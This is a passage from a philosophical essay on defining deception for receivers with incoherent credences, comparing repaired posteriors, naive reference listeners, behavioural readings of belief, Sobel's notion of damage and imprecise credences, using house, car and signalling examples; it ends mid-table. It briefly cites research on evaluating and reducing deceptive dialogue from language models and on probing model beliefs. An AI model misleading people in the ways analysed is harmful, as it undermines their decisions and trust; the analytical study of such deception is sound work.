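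## Substituting a coherent posterior for the receiver's own

Sobel's definition requires a posterior, which an incoherent receiver doesn't have. One way around this is to keep the definition and supply a coherent posterior. It can come from the receiver's own credences, adjusted until they obey the axioms of probability, or from a reference listener, a model receiver that stands in for the real one.

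### Repairing the numbers

In example A, a house has a leaking roof. The seller's message, m, leaves a buyer with a credence of 0.5 in "leaks" and 0.7 in "sound". Another message, n, would have left the buyer with 0.6 in "leaks" and 0.5 in "sound". The ratio of the credence after m to the credence after n is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for "leaks" and 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, for "sound". The true state has the smaller ratio, so m is deceptive according to the ratio test.

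As with the car buyer whose credences were 0.8 and 0.4, the definition itself disagrees. If n's share of the mixture is 0.83 and the rest goes entirely to "sound", the credence in "sound" after m should be

0.833 × 0.5 + 0.167 × 1 = 0.583.

It is actually 0.7.

The simplest repair is to divide each credence by the total. Another is to move to the nearest coherent credences, which *A little more on aggregating incoherent credences* (2017) describes as a natural idea. The most familiar measure of distance is squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the old credences and the new ones. With two states, minimising it means adding the same amount to both credences, or subtracting the same amount from both, until they total 1.

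Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, also consider a distance called binary KL divergence. For a single claim, it measures the distance between an original credence q and a repaired credence p as

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

This is the extra surprise that someone with credence q should expect if the true probability is p. With two states, we minimise the total by shifting the log odds of both credences by the same amount.

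The table applies the three repairs to example A and to example B, another invented case in which the roof leaks. The last three columns give the credence in "leaks" after each repair.

| Example and message | "Leaks" | "Sound" | Rescaled | Nearest by squared distance | Nearest by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after n | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
| A, after m | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
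| B, after n | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.620 |
| B, after m | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.710 |

In example A, m is deceptive under every repair, because each leaves the buyer less confident of the truth after m than after n. In example B, m is deceptive under rescaling, which lowers the credence in the truth from 0.667 to 0.600, but not under the other two repairs, which raise it.

The repairs disagree because rescaling preserves the ratio between the two credences, while the squared-distance repair preserves the gap between them. In example B, the buyer is twice as confident of "leaks" as of "sound" after n but only one and a half times as confident after m, while the gap grows from 0.2 after n to 0.3 after m. We cannot tell from the buyer's credences whether the ratio or the gap matters. The buyer is more confident of both the truth and the falsehood after m than after n.

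With two states, the three repairs can disagree only when one message leaves both of the receiver's credences higher than the other message does. If m leaves the receiver less confident of the truth and more confident of the falsehood than n would have, all three count m as deceptive. They also agree if the credences have the same total after both messages.

Applying the ratio test to the original numbers amounts to choosing rescaling, so it doesn't avoid the choice. Rescaling multiplies all the ratios by the same factor, so the smallest stays the smallest and the test gives the same result before and after. In example B the ratios are 2.25 for "leaks" and 3 for "sound", so m counts as deceptive under the test, as it does with rescaling.

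### Which repair to use

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares three ways to measure how incoherent a person's credences are. The first is to look for parts of the credences that are coherent, the second is to measure how much money the person would be sure to lose in a Dutch book, relative to some standard such as the size of the bets, and the third is to measure the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed the Dutch book approach. Staffel argues that one Dutch book measure and a corresponding distance measure work especially well.

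We can't tell which posterior to use from how incoherent the buyer is, even when betting losses and distances from coherence agree. After m in example B, the buyer is sure to lose 50 cents on a pair of $1 tickets, and the two credences have to come down by a total of 0.5 to be coherent. They could come down by 0.25 each, or by 0.3 and 0.2 as rescaling requires.

A more promising argument appeals to accuracy. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's credences more accurate, if the measures of incoherence and inaccuracy are suitably matched. Hess and Levine describe a related theorem about proper scoring rules, which penalise inaccurate forecasts in such a way that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their real credences. Each rule has its own measure of distance, and moving to the nearest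 coherent credences on that measure improves an incoherent forecaster's score whatever happens.

In example B, the buyer's credences after n are 0.4 that the roof leaks and 0.2 that it is sound. Summing the squared error on each claim gives a penalty of 0.40 if the roof leaks and 0.80 if it is sound. Moving to the nearest coherent point by squared distance, 0.6 and 0.4, reduces these penalties to 0.32 and 0.72. Rescaling the original credences to 0.667 and 0.333 instead gives penalties of 0.22 and 0.89, so the buyer would do worse than before if the roof were sound. That looks like a reason to prefer the squared-distance repair.

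But other scoring rules are also proper. One of them penalises a credence of q by q if the claim is false and by q − ln q if it is true. Under the distance that goes with this rule, rescaling is the nearest-point repair, and rescaling the same credences lowers the buyer's penalty by 0.11 whether or not the roof leaks. The logarithmic rule similarly favours the KL repair. Each of the three repairs is guaranteed to improve accuracy by its own standard, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

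Also, the accuracy argument is about which credences the buyer would do well to adopt, but whether the buyer was deceived depends on what they thought at the time.

Knowing how the incoherence arose is more useful. Hess and Levine show that if each credence is a frequency from a separate set of observations, the best estimate of the underlying probabilities minimises the KL distance with p and q swapped, giving more weight to larger sets. With two states and equal weights, this gives the same result as the squared-distance repair. In example B, the buyer's credences after m could come from two lists of ten comparable houses. Nine roofs on the first list leak and six on the second are sound, so 13 of the 20 roofs leak. That frequency, 0.65, matches the squared-distance repair.

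Suppose instead that the buyer scored each claim by how strongly the evidence supported it, without intending the scores to add up to 1. Then only the ratios between the scores are meaningful, and rescaling them is the better repair.

Often nobody knows where the numbers came from. In that case I would not trust a verdict that depends on which repair one chooses. One can try all three repairs and call the message deceptive only if they agree, as they do in example A but not in example B.

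### Limits of repair

The result also depends on what the questioner asked. The buyer in example B might answer the question about leaks twice after m, giving 0.9 both times. If the repair treats these answers as two separate credences, it counts the 0.9 twice, and the nearest point by squared distance moves from 0.65 to 0.73 even though the buyer's opinion hasn't changed.

When a receiver gives varying answers to the same questions, the result can depend on whether we average them before or after repairing them. *A little more on aggregating incoherent credences* makes this point about the similar problem of combining different people's credences. Suppose a buyer gives "leaks" 0.9 on one occasion and 0.4 on another, and gives "sound" 0.6 both times. If we rescale each pair to sum to 1 and then average, "leaks" gets 0.50, but if we average first, it gets 0.52. The squared-distance repair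 gives 0.525 in either order.

With three or more states, the nearest coherent credences can give zero to a state that the receiver considers possible. Suppose a buyer gives 0.9 to "sound", 0.8 to "leaks at the chimney" and 0.1 to "leaks at the gutter", which is the truth. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. On Sobel's definition, a message that leaves no credence in the truth is automatically deceptive if some other message would have left some. The actual buyer had not ruled out the truth, and rescaling would have given the truth a credence of about 0.06.

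A small repair is less worrying, though not always harmless. The language models that Dies and colleagues probed typically needed adjustments of only a few percentage points, but the researchers warn that such adjustments could still change the result on measures that use a threshold. Under Sobel's definition with two states, a repair cannot change which message leaves the receiver with the higher credence in the truth if it moves each credence by at most 0.02 and the original two are more than 0.04 apart.

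The more serious problem is that a repair nearly always produces an answer, even when there is no opinion to repair. Cleo's three measures of confidence in the second car were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. The nearest single number by squared distance is their average, 0.53. Nothing suggests that Cleo is 53 per cent confident of anything, so we would learn very little about her from a verdict based on that number.

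Hess and Levine recognise a similar possibility for language models. They suggest training several probes on a model's internal activations and measuring how far the resulting credences are from a coherent set. If the distance is close to zero, we might say the model has beliefs about the claims in question. If it is large, the model may not have such beliefs, or the probes may have failed to detect them. This seems the right way to treat repairs generally. Repairing the credences of a receiver like Ann, who was nearly coherent, adjusts a belief state she already has, whereas repairing Cleo's invents one.

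One could instead make the receiver's credences coherent before the message arrives and then work out the message's effect. Bayesians normally expect people to update by conditionalization, which means adopting their earlier credences conditional on the new evidence. De Bona and Staffel (*Updating Incoherent Credences*, 2021) point out that this rule is undefined for incoherent starting credences. They extend one of the main arguments for it, about bets made before and after learning something, to identify a property that a good updating plan should have whether or not the person starts out coherent. But such a plan gives the posterior the receiver ought to have reached, and if we aren't going to use the receiver's actual response to the message, we can use a model receiver from the start.

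### A listener that trusts what it hears

Abdulhai and colleagues, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, describe a very simple reference listener. They represent the world as a list of features, each either true or false, such as whether a house has a garage. The speaker may give a value for a feature, correctly or incorrectly, or leave it out. The naive listener assumes that whatever the speaker says about a feature is true with probability 1−ε, where ε is a small number, and updates by Bayes' rule. (In their dialogue experiments, they ask a language model for the listener's beliefs instead.)

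Say that ε is 0.1, that the listener begins with a credence of 0.5 in "leaks", and that the roof does leak. If the seller says the roof is sound, the listener's credence in "leaks" falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

If the seller admits that the roof leaks, the listener's credence that it leaks rises to 0.9. If the seller doesn't mention the roof, and the listener infers nothing from the silence, the credence stays at 0.5. On Sobel's definition, saying that the roof is sound and staying silent are both deceptive, because each leaves the listener further from the truth than an admission would.

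The naive listener's posterior is easy to calculate and requires no information about the real receiver's credences, so it works equally well for Cleo and for the purchasing office with its rulebook. But the naive listener is a poor model of how people interpret what they hear. If the seller repeats that the roof is sound, and the listener treats the repetition as independent evidence, its credence in "leaks" falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. The naive listener also misses much of what people would infer. A seller who truthfully says "We repainted the bedroom ceiling last month" may be hiding a water stain and hoping the buyer takes the new paint as a sign of good upkeep. The naive listener learns only that the ceiling has new paint, unless its prior beliefs connect paint with roofs.

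The verdict can change with the choice of reference listener. Sobel defines a credulous receiver as one who takes a message's accepted meaning to be certainly true, which amounts to setting ε to zero. He contrasts this with a receiver who knows how senders actually behave. Suppose sellers in a town call sound roofs "superb" and leaking roofs "sound". A seller who describes a leaking roof as "sound" to a credulous newcomer and a local is lying to both, but deceives only the newcomer, who becomes certain that the roof is sound. The local becomes certain that it leaks.

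### The information in a signal

Brian Skyrms defines deception without referring to the receiver's beliefs. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that Skyrms wanted a theory broad enough to cover bacteria, which send and receive signals but have no obvious mental life. On his account, a signal carries information if it changes the probabilities of states of the world. It is misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state, and deceptive if senders send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense.

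The probabilities come from how often senders use the signal in each state. Take the purchasing office that approves any supplier whose certificate is in order, and suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers meet the required standard. All of those send a valid certificate, and a quarter of the rest send a convincing forgery. Among suppliers whose certificates look right, the proportion that meet the standard is

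0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.94.

A forged certificate therefore lowers the probability of the true state, in which the supplier falls short, from 0.20 to 0.06. If the forger gains a contract and the office loses money, the forgery is deceptive on Skyrms's account, even though nobody in the office had any credences.

Fallis and Lewis agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms counts too many signals as misleading. In one of their examples, the females of a species are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability. Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal, and aquatic females send another. When an amphibious female signals, the probability that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does the probability that she is terrestrial, so Skyrms has to call her signal misleading. But it only rules out a false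 possibility, which brings the male closer to the truth. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez similarly complains that perfectly cooperative signalling can qualify as deceptive under theories like Skyrms's.

However, checking only whether the probability of the truth went up is too simple. A comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a blog post about these theories, describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send the searcher in the opposite direction. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability of south rises to 2/3, so the searcher goes the wrong way. Sobel's definition handles this case well because it compares "south" with what the witness could have said, and hearing "north" would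 have raised the probability of north to 2/3.

The coherent posterior also depends on when we measure the frequencies. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes fireflies for whom a dark patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. When predators begin to imitate the flash, their first victims are clearly misled. Once imitation is common and the fireflies have adapted to it, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, so the predator's signal doubles the probability that a predator is present.

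Fallis and Lewis initially accepted that the predator's flash is not deceptive in such a case. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose an account of what signals mean that allows mimicry to mislead. I think the later view is closer to what most people would say. A buyer who knows that some certificates are forged, and correctly allows for this, can still be taken in by one. But the later view depends on what the signal is supposed to mean, which the frequencies alone do not supply.

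### Whether this receiver was deceived

The obvious objection to using a reference listener is that we then assess the message without considering its effect on the person who heard it. A buyer who has read the surveyor's report may ignore the seller's claim that the roof is sound. The naive listener's credence that the roof leaks drops to 0.1, so the message counts as deceptive even though the seller has not deceived this buyer.

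The opposite mistake, missing a real deception, is more troubling. Suppose a seller knows that a buyer treats any mention of an inspection as proof that a house is sound. The seller truthfully says that an inspector came in May but omits that the inspector found a leak. The buyer is now convinced that the roof is sound, though an ordinary listener would not be. The naive listener has learned only that an inspection took place, and would know just as little about the roof if the seller had said nothing.

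One reply is that a standard for senders may not have to depend on what happened to each receiver. Senders choose their words in advance, often for many people at once, and can't be expected to know how coherent each person's beliefs are. Sobel notes that the United States Federal Trade Commission judges whether a practice is misleading from the point of view of a consumer who acts reasonably. He adds that "reasonable" could mean credulous, fully rational or something in between, and that the choice will affect what counts as deception. A regulator can at least announce its choice beforehand, so that sellers know what kind of consumer they have to avoid misleading.

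I find this reply convincing as a defence of rules about messages, although such a rule should take account of what the sender knows about its audience, or it won't cover the seller with the inspection story. If a regulator wants to prohibit a forged certificate, it makes little difference whether the office that received it had coherent credences. But if the office wants to establish that the forger deceived it, for example to claim compensation, it has to show both that the certificate would have misled a reference listener and that the certificate affected what the office did.

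## Reading belief from what the receiver does

The purchasing office that accepted a forged certificate has no credences to repair, but it did approve a supplier. The behavioural reading judges belief from such choices by comparing them with what the receiver would do if it knew whether the claim was true. Applying Ward and colleagues' definition to a real receiver requires finding out what the receiver does in three situations.

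### Comparing three choices

Start with a claim and a decision that might depend on it.

1. Record what the receiver chooses after the sender's message.
2. Record what it chooses after the same message and verified evidence that the claim is true.
3. Record what it chooses after the same message and verified evidence that the claim is false.

The receiver believes the claim if its first choice matches the second and differs from the third. The options and their payoffs should be the same for all three choices. So should the message, because it can affect a choice in ways unrelated to the claim, as when a buyer warms to a friendly seller.

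Whether the office has been deceived can depend on which claim we test. Suppose the office approves the forger, and would also have approved if the issuing body had confirmed that the certificate was genuine, but would have rejected a certificate it knew to be forged. Then it believes the certificate is genuine. But it may not believe that the supplier meets the required standard. If the rulebook mentions only certificates, the office would act the same way even with proof that the supplier falls short, so that claim fails the second half of the definition. In that case, the forger has deceived the office about the certificate but not about whether the supplier meets the standard.

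As with the coherence tests, a language model can start each step afresh, but a test on people has to use similar decisions, or similar people, for the different steps. If it uses different people, the result describes the group and may not be true of the person who complains of deception.

The procedure also works when there are more than two options. Sahbane and colleagues constructed a game in which a signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2, with equal probability) and sends a report to a target that bets on the number. One time in ten, the signaller gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2, and a deceptive signaller then reports that number instead of the true one. If the number is 0 and the signaller reports 1, the target bets on 1, as it would if it could see that the number was 1. If it learned that the number was not 1, it could infer that the report was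 deceptive and bet on 0. It therefore believes that the number is 1.

### When the receiver's choices vary

Many receivers don't make the same choice every time. For these, one can repeat each step and compare how often the receiver chooses a given option:

score = (rate after message − rate given false) / (rate given true − rate given false).

Suppose a language model that buys cars for a dealer buys 70 times out of 100 after the seller's message, 90 times when there is also a clean inspection report, and 10 times when the report instead lists a serious fault. (Figures in this section without a source are illustrative.) The score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model buys as often as it does with the clean report, and a score of 0 means it buys as often as it does with the report of a fault. Counting refusals instead of purchases gives the same score. With three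 or more options, one should decide in advance which to count.

The score can differ from the receiver's credence. A receiver that buys whenever its credence exceeds 0.5 will buy every time if its credence is 0.6, and so score 1. A score of 0.75 might come from a receiver that is fully convinced three times out of four, or from one that is always close to its threshold. Scores above 1 or below 0 are also possible, by chance or because the sender is more persuasive than the evidence. Any cut-off for calling the receiver a believer is a convention, so it is best to fix it before seeing the results.

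If the two rates with evidence are equal, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Either the receiver's choice doesn't depend on the claim, or the receiver ignored the evidence. Nearly equal rates make the score unreliable. If the model buys in 53 of 100 trials after the message, 52 of 100 with a clean report and 48 of 100 with a bad one, the score is 1.25. This score is meaningless because the two evidence rates differ by only 4 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 7. One should check that the difference is larger than chance would explain before calculating a score.

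This procedure never uses the receiver's probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether they are coherent. By contrast, the listener in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* has a belief over states of the world and takes whichever action maximises its expected reward given that belief. Cleo's three measures of confidence ranked the cars differently, but she can still buy a car after hearing the seller, buy it after a clean report and refuse it after a bad one. If she does all three, she believes that the car is sound, even though no number describes how confident she is.

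### The case for judging by behaviour

Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, think that believing something is nothing more than being disposed to act and react as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, although we know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head. The encyclopedia lists Eric Schwitzgebel, and arguably Frank Ramsey, as liberal dispositionalists.

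Daniel Dennett holds a related view, called interpretationism, on which having a belief is just behaving in a pattern that we can capture by attributing that belief. For example, if a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, we can see what these actions have in common by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs.

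These views make it easier to defend applying the behavioural reading to offices and language models, since we don't have to settle what happens inside them. But they don't support the three-step procedure as it stands. Dennett looks for patterns across a lot of behaviour, whereas the procedure uses one decision. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) counts dispositions to think and feel in certain ways as part of belief, along with dispositions to act.

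The main objection to defining belief by behaviour goes back at least to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. People with the same belief behave differently if their desires or other beliefs differ. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help. Anyone who defines a belief by behaviour therefore has to mention desires and other beliefs, which are the sort of thing the definition was supposed to explain.

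The three-step procedure avoids part of this problem because it compares the receiver with itself, which keeps the desires the same. A man who enjoys getting wet leaves his umbrella at home whether he has seen proof that it will rain or proof that it won't. The procedure yields no result for him, which is better than concluding that he expects sunshine. It can still yield a wrong result when a receiver's desires make it act on a possibility it considers unlikely.

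### High stakes

Suppose that in the war game, attacking a weak signaller is worth 10 points to the target instead of 1, and nothing else changes. The signaller still always defends, so the target's credence that the signaller is strong remains 0.9. The expected scores are now

attack: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

hold off: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The target attacks. It would also attack if it saw that the signaller was weak, and would hold off if it saw that the signaller was strong. So it "believes" that the signaller is weak, with a credence of 0.1. (A weak signaller would now do better to retreat, since defending no longer prevents an attack, so these policies are no longer in equilibrium. The definition of belief doesn't require them to be.)

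If attacking a weak signaller scores k, the target attacks when its credence in "weak" is above 1/(k+1). The threshold is 0.5 when k is 1, about 0.09 when k is 10, and 0.01 when k is 99. So if we read belief from action, a large enough payoff can make the target count as believing almost anything it hasn't ruled out.

This affects who counts as a deceiver. In the original game, a weak signaller that defends has deceived the target. With the higher stakes, the target supposedly believes that the signaller is weak, which is true, so there is no deception, even though the target's credences have not changed. One might accept that result because the bluff failed, but the result in the following case is harder to accept.

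Reading belief from behaviour can count accurate information about a risk as deception. Suppose an insurance seller truthfully tells a homeowner that one house in ten on her street will flood in the next decade. A flood would cost her $50,000 and the insurance costs $2,000, so she buys it. She would also have bought it if she had known that her house would flood, but not if she had known that it wouldn't. On the behavioural reading, she therefore believes that her house will flood. The house doesn't flood, and the seller, who spoke to get her to buy, doesn't believe that it will. All three of Ward and colleagues' conditions for deception are met.

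Ward and colleagues argue that acting as though one were certain is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence in the war game, where the signaller cares whether the target attacks and not about its credences. It doesn't help with the homeowner, who isn't acting as though she were certain in any ordinary sense. If she were certain of a flood, she would pay $10,000 for the insurance. She won't, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of only $5,000.

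One could therefore repeat the procedure at several prices and say that she believes in the flood only if she acts accordingly at all of them. But finding the price at which a receiver changes its decision amounts to measuring its credence with bets, and an incoherent receiver's bets on a claim may be inconsistent with its bets on the denial. A simpler precaution is to use a decision in which wrongly acting on the claim is about as bad for the receiver as wrongly ignoring it. For a receiver with coherent credences, believing the claim then means having a credence above about one half. Finding such a decision requires some idea of what the receiver values.

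### Equivalent choices in different words

The verdict can also depend on the wording of the decision, as it did for the weaker language models whose thresholds shifted between equivalent prompts. Suppose a house seller says the roof is sound, and the buyer then fills in a form about a guarantee that covers roof repairs. On one version of the form, the buyer can add the guarantee for $500. On the other, the price includes the guarantee, and the buyer can give it up for a $500 reduction. The final price with the guarantee is the same on both forms, and so is the final price without it.

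The buyer would go without the guarantee on either form if they had proof that the roof was sound, and would take it on either form if they had proof that it leaked. After hearing only the seller, they leave whichever form they receive unchanged. They therefore go without the guarantee on the first form, as though the roof were sound, and take it on the second, as though it leaked. The buyer therefore both believes and does not believe that the roof is sound.

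We could avoid the contradiction by saying that the buyer has beliefs only relative to a particular decision. Ward and colleagues' definition in fact applies to the decision the agent faces in the game. But then, if the roof leaks, whether the seller has deceived the buyer depends on which form the buyer happened to receive. That might be the right result if the seller chose the form so that the buyer would act on the false statement, but it is strange if an estate agent picked the form at random.

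Philosophers who identify belief with patterns of behaviour tend to accept that some cases have no answer. Dennett and Donald Davidson both allow that incompatible interpretations of a person may be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Schwitzgebel writes of "in-between" believing, which *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) explains as cases where it is not clear whether someone has the belief. On his account, believing something means matching a typical set of dispositions to a greater or lesser degree.

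Someone judging deception can calculate a separate score for each wording of the claim. Scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 would support the conclusion that the receiver believes the claim. Scores of 0.95 and 0.10 would not support any conclusion about what it believes in general, and averaging them to about 0.53 would hide the inconsistency.

### Beliefs that change no choice

Suppose the neighbour who heard that a closed bridge was open is completely convinced but never crosses the river. No decision of hers depends on the bridge, so her score is undefined and she does not satisfy the second half of the definition. On the behavioural reading, nobody can deceive her about the bridge. If she decides to cross it next year, the man's old lie will become deception then.

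This resembles another standard objection to dispositionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion private, and an American who rarely leaves home but believes there is at least one church in Nice. Unlike a test that looks only at choices, Schwitzgebel's broader account can handle the Muscovite, because it includes what he says to himself in private.

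Researchers have met the same difficulty with artificial agents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network that learned to predict other agents from their behaviour. The paper notes that it is difficult to extract beliefs that don't show up immediately in behaviour, so the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought various objects were, and trained the network to predict these reports as well.

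One could ask the neighbour which route she would recommend to a visitor, or offer her a small bet on whether the bridge is open. This extends the definition from choices she faces to choices she could face, as a dispositionalist would recommend. The extension seems sensible, but one should check that the new choice reveals an opinion she already had. A person who has never thought about the bridge may form an opinion only when offered a bet.

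Sobel's definition allows deception that has no effect on behaviour, so it does not require reading belief from what the receiver does. In one of his examples, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the receiver tries to guess it. The sender sends the same message whatever the number is, so the receiver guesses 0.5. Any other message would make the receiver certain that the number was 0.5. When the number is 0.5, the sender therefore deceives the receiver by sending the usual message, because a different one would have revealed the truth. The receiver guesses 0.5 in both cases.

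### What choices cannot identify

In the high-stakes game, a target with a credence of 0.1 in "weak" gets the same verdict as one that is certain of it. An all-or-nothing notion of belief can lose this much information, a limit that Ward and colleagues acknowledge. The score doesn't distinguish the two targets either, because both attack every time.

The other limit they acknowledge is that it may be impossible to identify beliefs from behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people saw an agent choose where to eat and wrote down explanations. Some thought it didn't know that a doughnut shop was open, some that it falsely believed a noodle shop was open, and others that it preferred a different doughnut shop. The agent's single choice was compatible with all of these. The three-step procedure can rule out some explanations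 by changing only the evidence, but it doesn't show what the receiver would do in a different decision.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this is a problem even under generous assumptions. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. They construct two internal models that fit all the observations equally well but differ when patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. For these patients, the first treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of cases and the second in 80 per cent according to one model, while according to the other the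 first succeeds in 80 per cent and the second in 40 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the system's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for them.

Observing a system in more environments narrows the range of internal models it could have. But Bellot and colleagues also show that we can infer nothing about what it will do in a new environment unless we assume something about how its real goals relate to the ones we observe. These are reasons to test several decisions when judging deception, and to limit the conclusion to decisions like those. If a language model recommends a car after hearing the seller's claim, that is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to insure the car.

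### Damage

Sobel also defines a concept that he calls damage, which bypasses belief. A message m is damaging in state θ if there is some other message n such that

U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)),

where y(m) is what the receiver does after m, and U is the receiver's payoff. In words, another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. Since the definition contains no posterior, it applies to incoherent receivers without modification. The forged certificate is damaging if the office loses money on the supplier and would have rejected an application without a certificate.

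This gives better results than the belief test when the stakes are high. In the changed war game, the target attacks whether the signaller defends or retreats, and a message can't do damage if the receiver responds to every message in the same way. A target that attacks a strong signaller has made a reasonable bet and lost. The insurance seller also doesn't count as deceptive if we take the state to be what the seller knows, which is that one house in ten will flood. Given that risk, buying insurance leaves the homeowner $3,000 better off on average, and no other message would have led her to a better decision.

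Sobel regards damage as a consequence of deception, not as part of its definition. A doctor who hides a painful diagnosis may deceive a patient and still benefit them. The Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if it has a material impact on consumers. Sobel thinks this makes sense for an agency whose purpose is to protect consumers, and says his notion of damage captures all the conditions in the commission's definition.

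In a later paper, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) asks when the two concepts coincide, pairing different definitions of deception with different kinds of receiver. For each pair, one belief is more deceptive than another exactly when it never leads any receiver of that kind to a better decision and leads some to a worse one. The car with the cracked engine shows how much the kind of receiver matters. After message n, the credences in "sound", "worn gearbox" and "cracked engine" were 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. After m they were 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30, and after k they were 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30.

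| What the receiver has to decide | A message is more deceptive than n if | m | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy the car | It raises the credence in "sound" | Yes | Yes |
| Which state is the true one, with one right action for each | It lowers the true state's credence by the largest proportion | Yes | No |
| Anything at all | Moving its credences straight towards the truth would lead to those after n | No | No |

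The middle row is the definition from Sobel's earlier paper. A buyer with as much to gain as to lose would buy after k, when their credence that the car is sound is 0.65, but not after n, when it is 0.20. So k is deceptive for that buyer, even though the earlier definition excludes it. In the last row, neither m nor k is deceptive, because some receivers would do better after m or k than after n. For example, an owner who is only deciding whether to replace the gearbox is less likely to waste money after m, because their credence in "worn gearbox" has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15.

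Sobel's results assume that the receiver makes the best choice given its beliefs, and that those beliefs are probabilities. Without these assumptions, a message can be damaging without being deceptive in any ordinary sense. Suppose a surveyor truthfully tells a nervous buyer that a house has a few harmless cracks, and the buyer panics and withdraws from a good purchase. The message was damaging, because the buyer would have made a better decision if the surveyor had lied and said there were no cracks.

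Measuring the harm against what a cleverer receiver would have done would be even worse. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) does something like this for artificial agents in games. It defines a victim's regret as the difference between its expected reward and that of an agent able to see through the deception. This usefully measures how much an agent loses by failing to recognise a bluff. But if the victim is also bad at acting on what it knows, some of the difference may be due to its own mistakes, which the sender shouldn't be blamed for.

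## Reading belief as a set of probabilities

The imprecise-credence reading represents the receiver's credences as a set of probability distributions, whereas the behavioural reading ignores them. Each distribution is coherent, so Sobel's definition of deception applies to it. This gives a separate verdict for each distribution, and it is hard to combine them into a single verdict on whether the receiver was deceived.

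### Why use a set

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An onlooker has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Any exact figure seems arbitrary, and giving a range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest. Elga rejects this answer, but it has many defenders. The statistician Peter Walley thinks lack of information is the most important reason for imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi says a precise judgement can be unwarranted even for someone thinking clearly and coolly.

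The philosopher James Joyce makes a related argument about the weight of evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates with two coins. One has landed heads in about 50 of 100 tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and it may be biased either way. A receiver with a single credence will probably give heads 0.5 in both cases, which hides how much more it knows about the first coin. A receiver with a set of credences gives heads only 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

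Levi also used sets to represent conflict. A committee whose members disagree has no single credence, and averaging their credences can contradict something they all accept, such as the independence of two events. Levi thought one person could be conflicted in the same way. Sets are therefore an attractive way to represent receivers like the purchasing office, if its staff have opinions of their own, and perhaps some incoherent individuals.

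The car buyer with credences of 0.8 in "sound" and 0.4 in "faulty" might be stating upper limits. If "faulty" has a probability of at most 0.4, "sound" has a probability of at least 0.6, so the buyer's credences in "sound" run from 0.6 to 0.8. Someone with that set of probabilities who wanted to be sure of a fair bet would pay at most 60 cents for the $1 ticket on "sound". If the buyer pays 80 cents, the upper-limit interpretation is probably wrong.

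The usual way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. Suppose a second buyer's credences in "sound" range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the car is actually faulty. As before, sellers of sound cars say "It has never given any trouble" nine times in ten, and sellers of faulty cars say it six times in ten. Otherwise they say "The gearbox slips". (The numerical examples in this section are illustrations unless a source is named.)

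| Credence in "sound" before | After "never any trouble" | After "the gearbox slips" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
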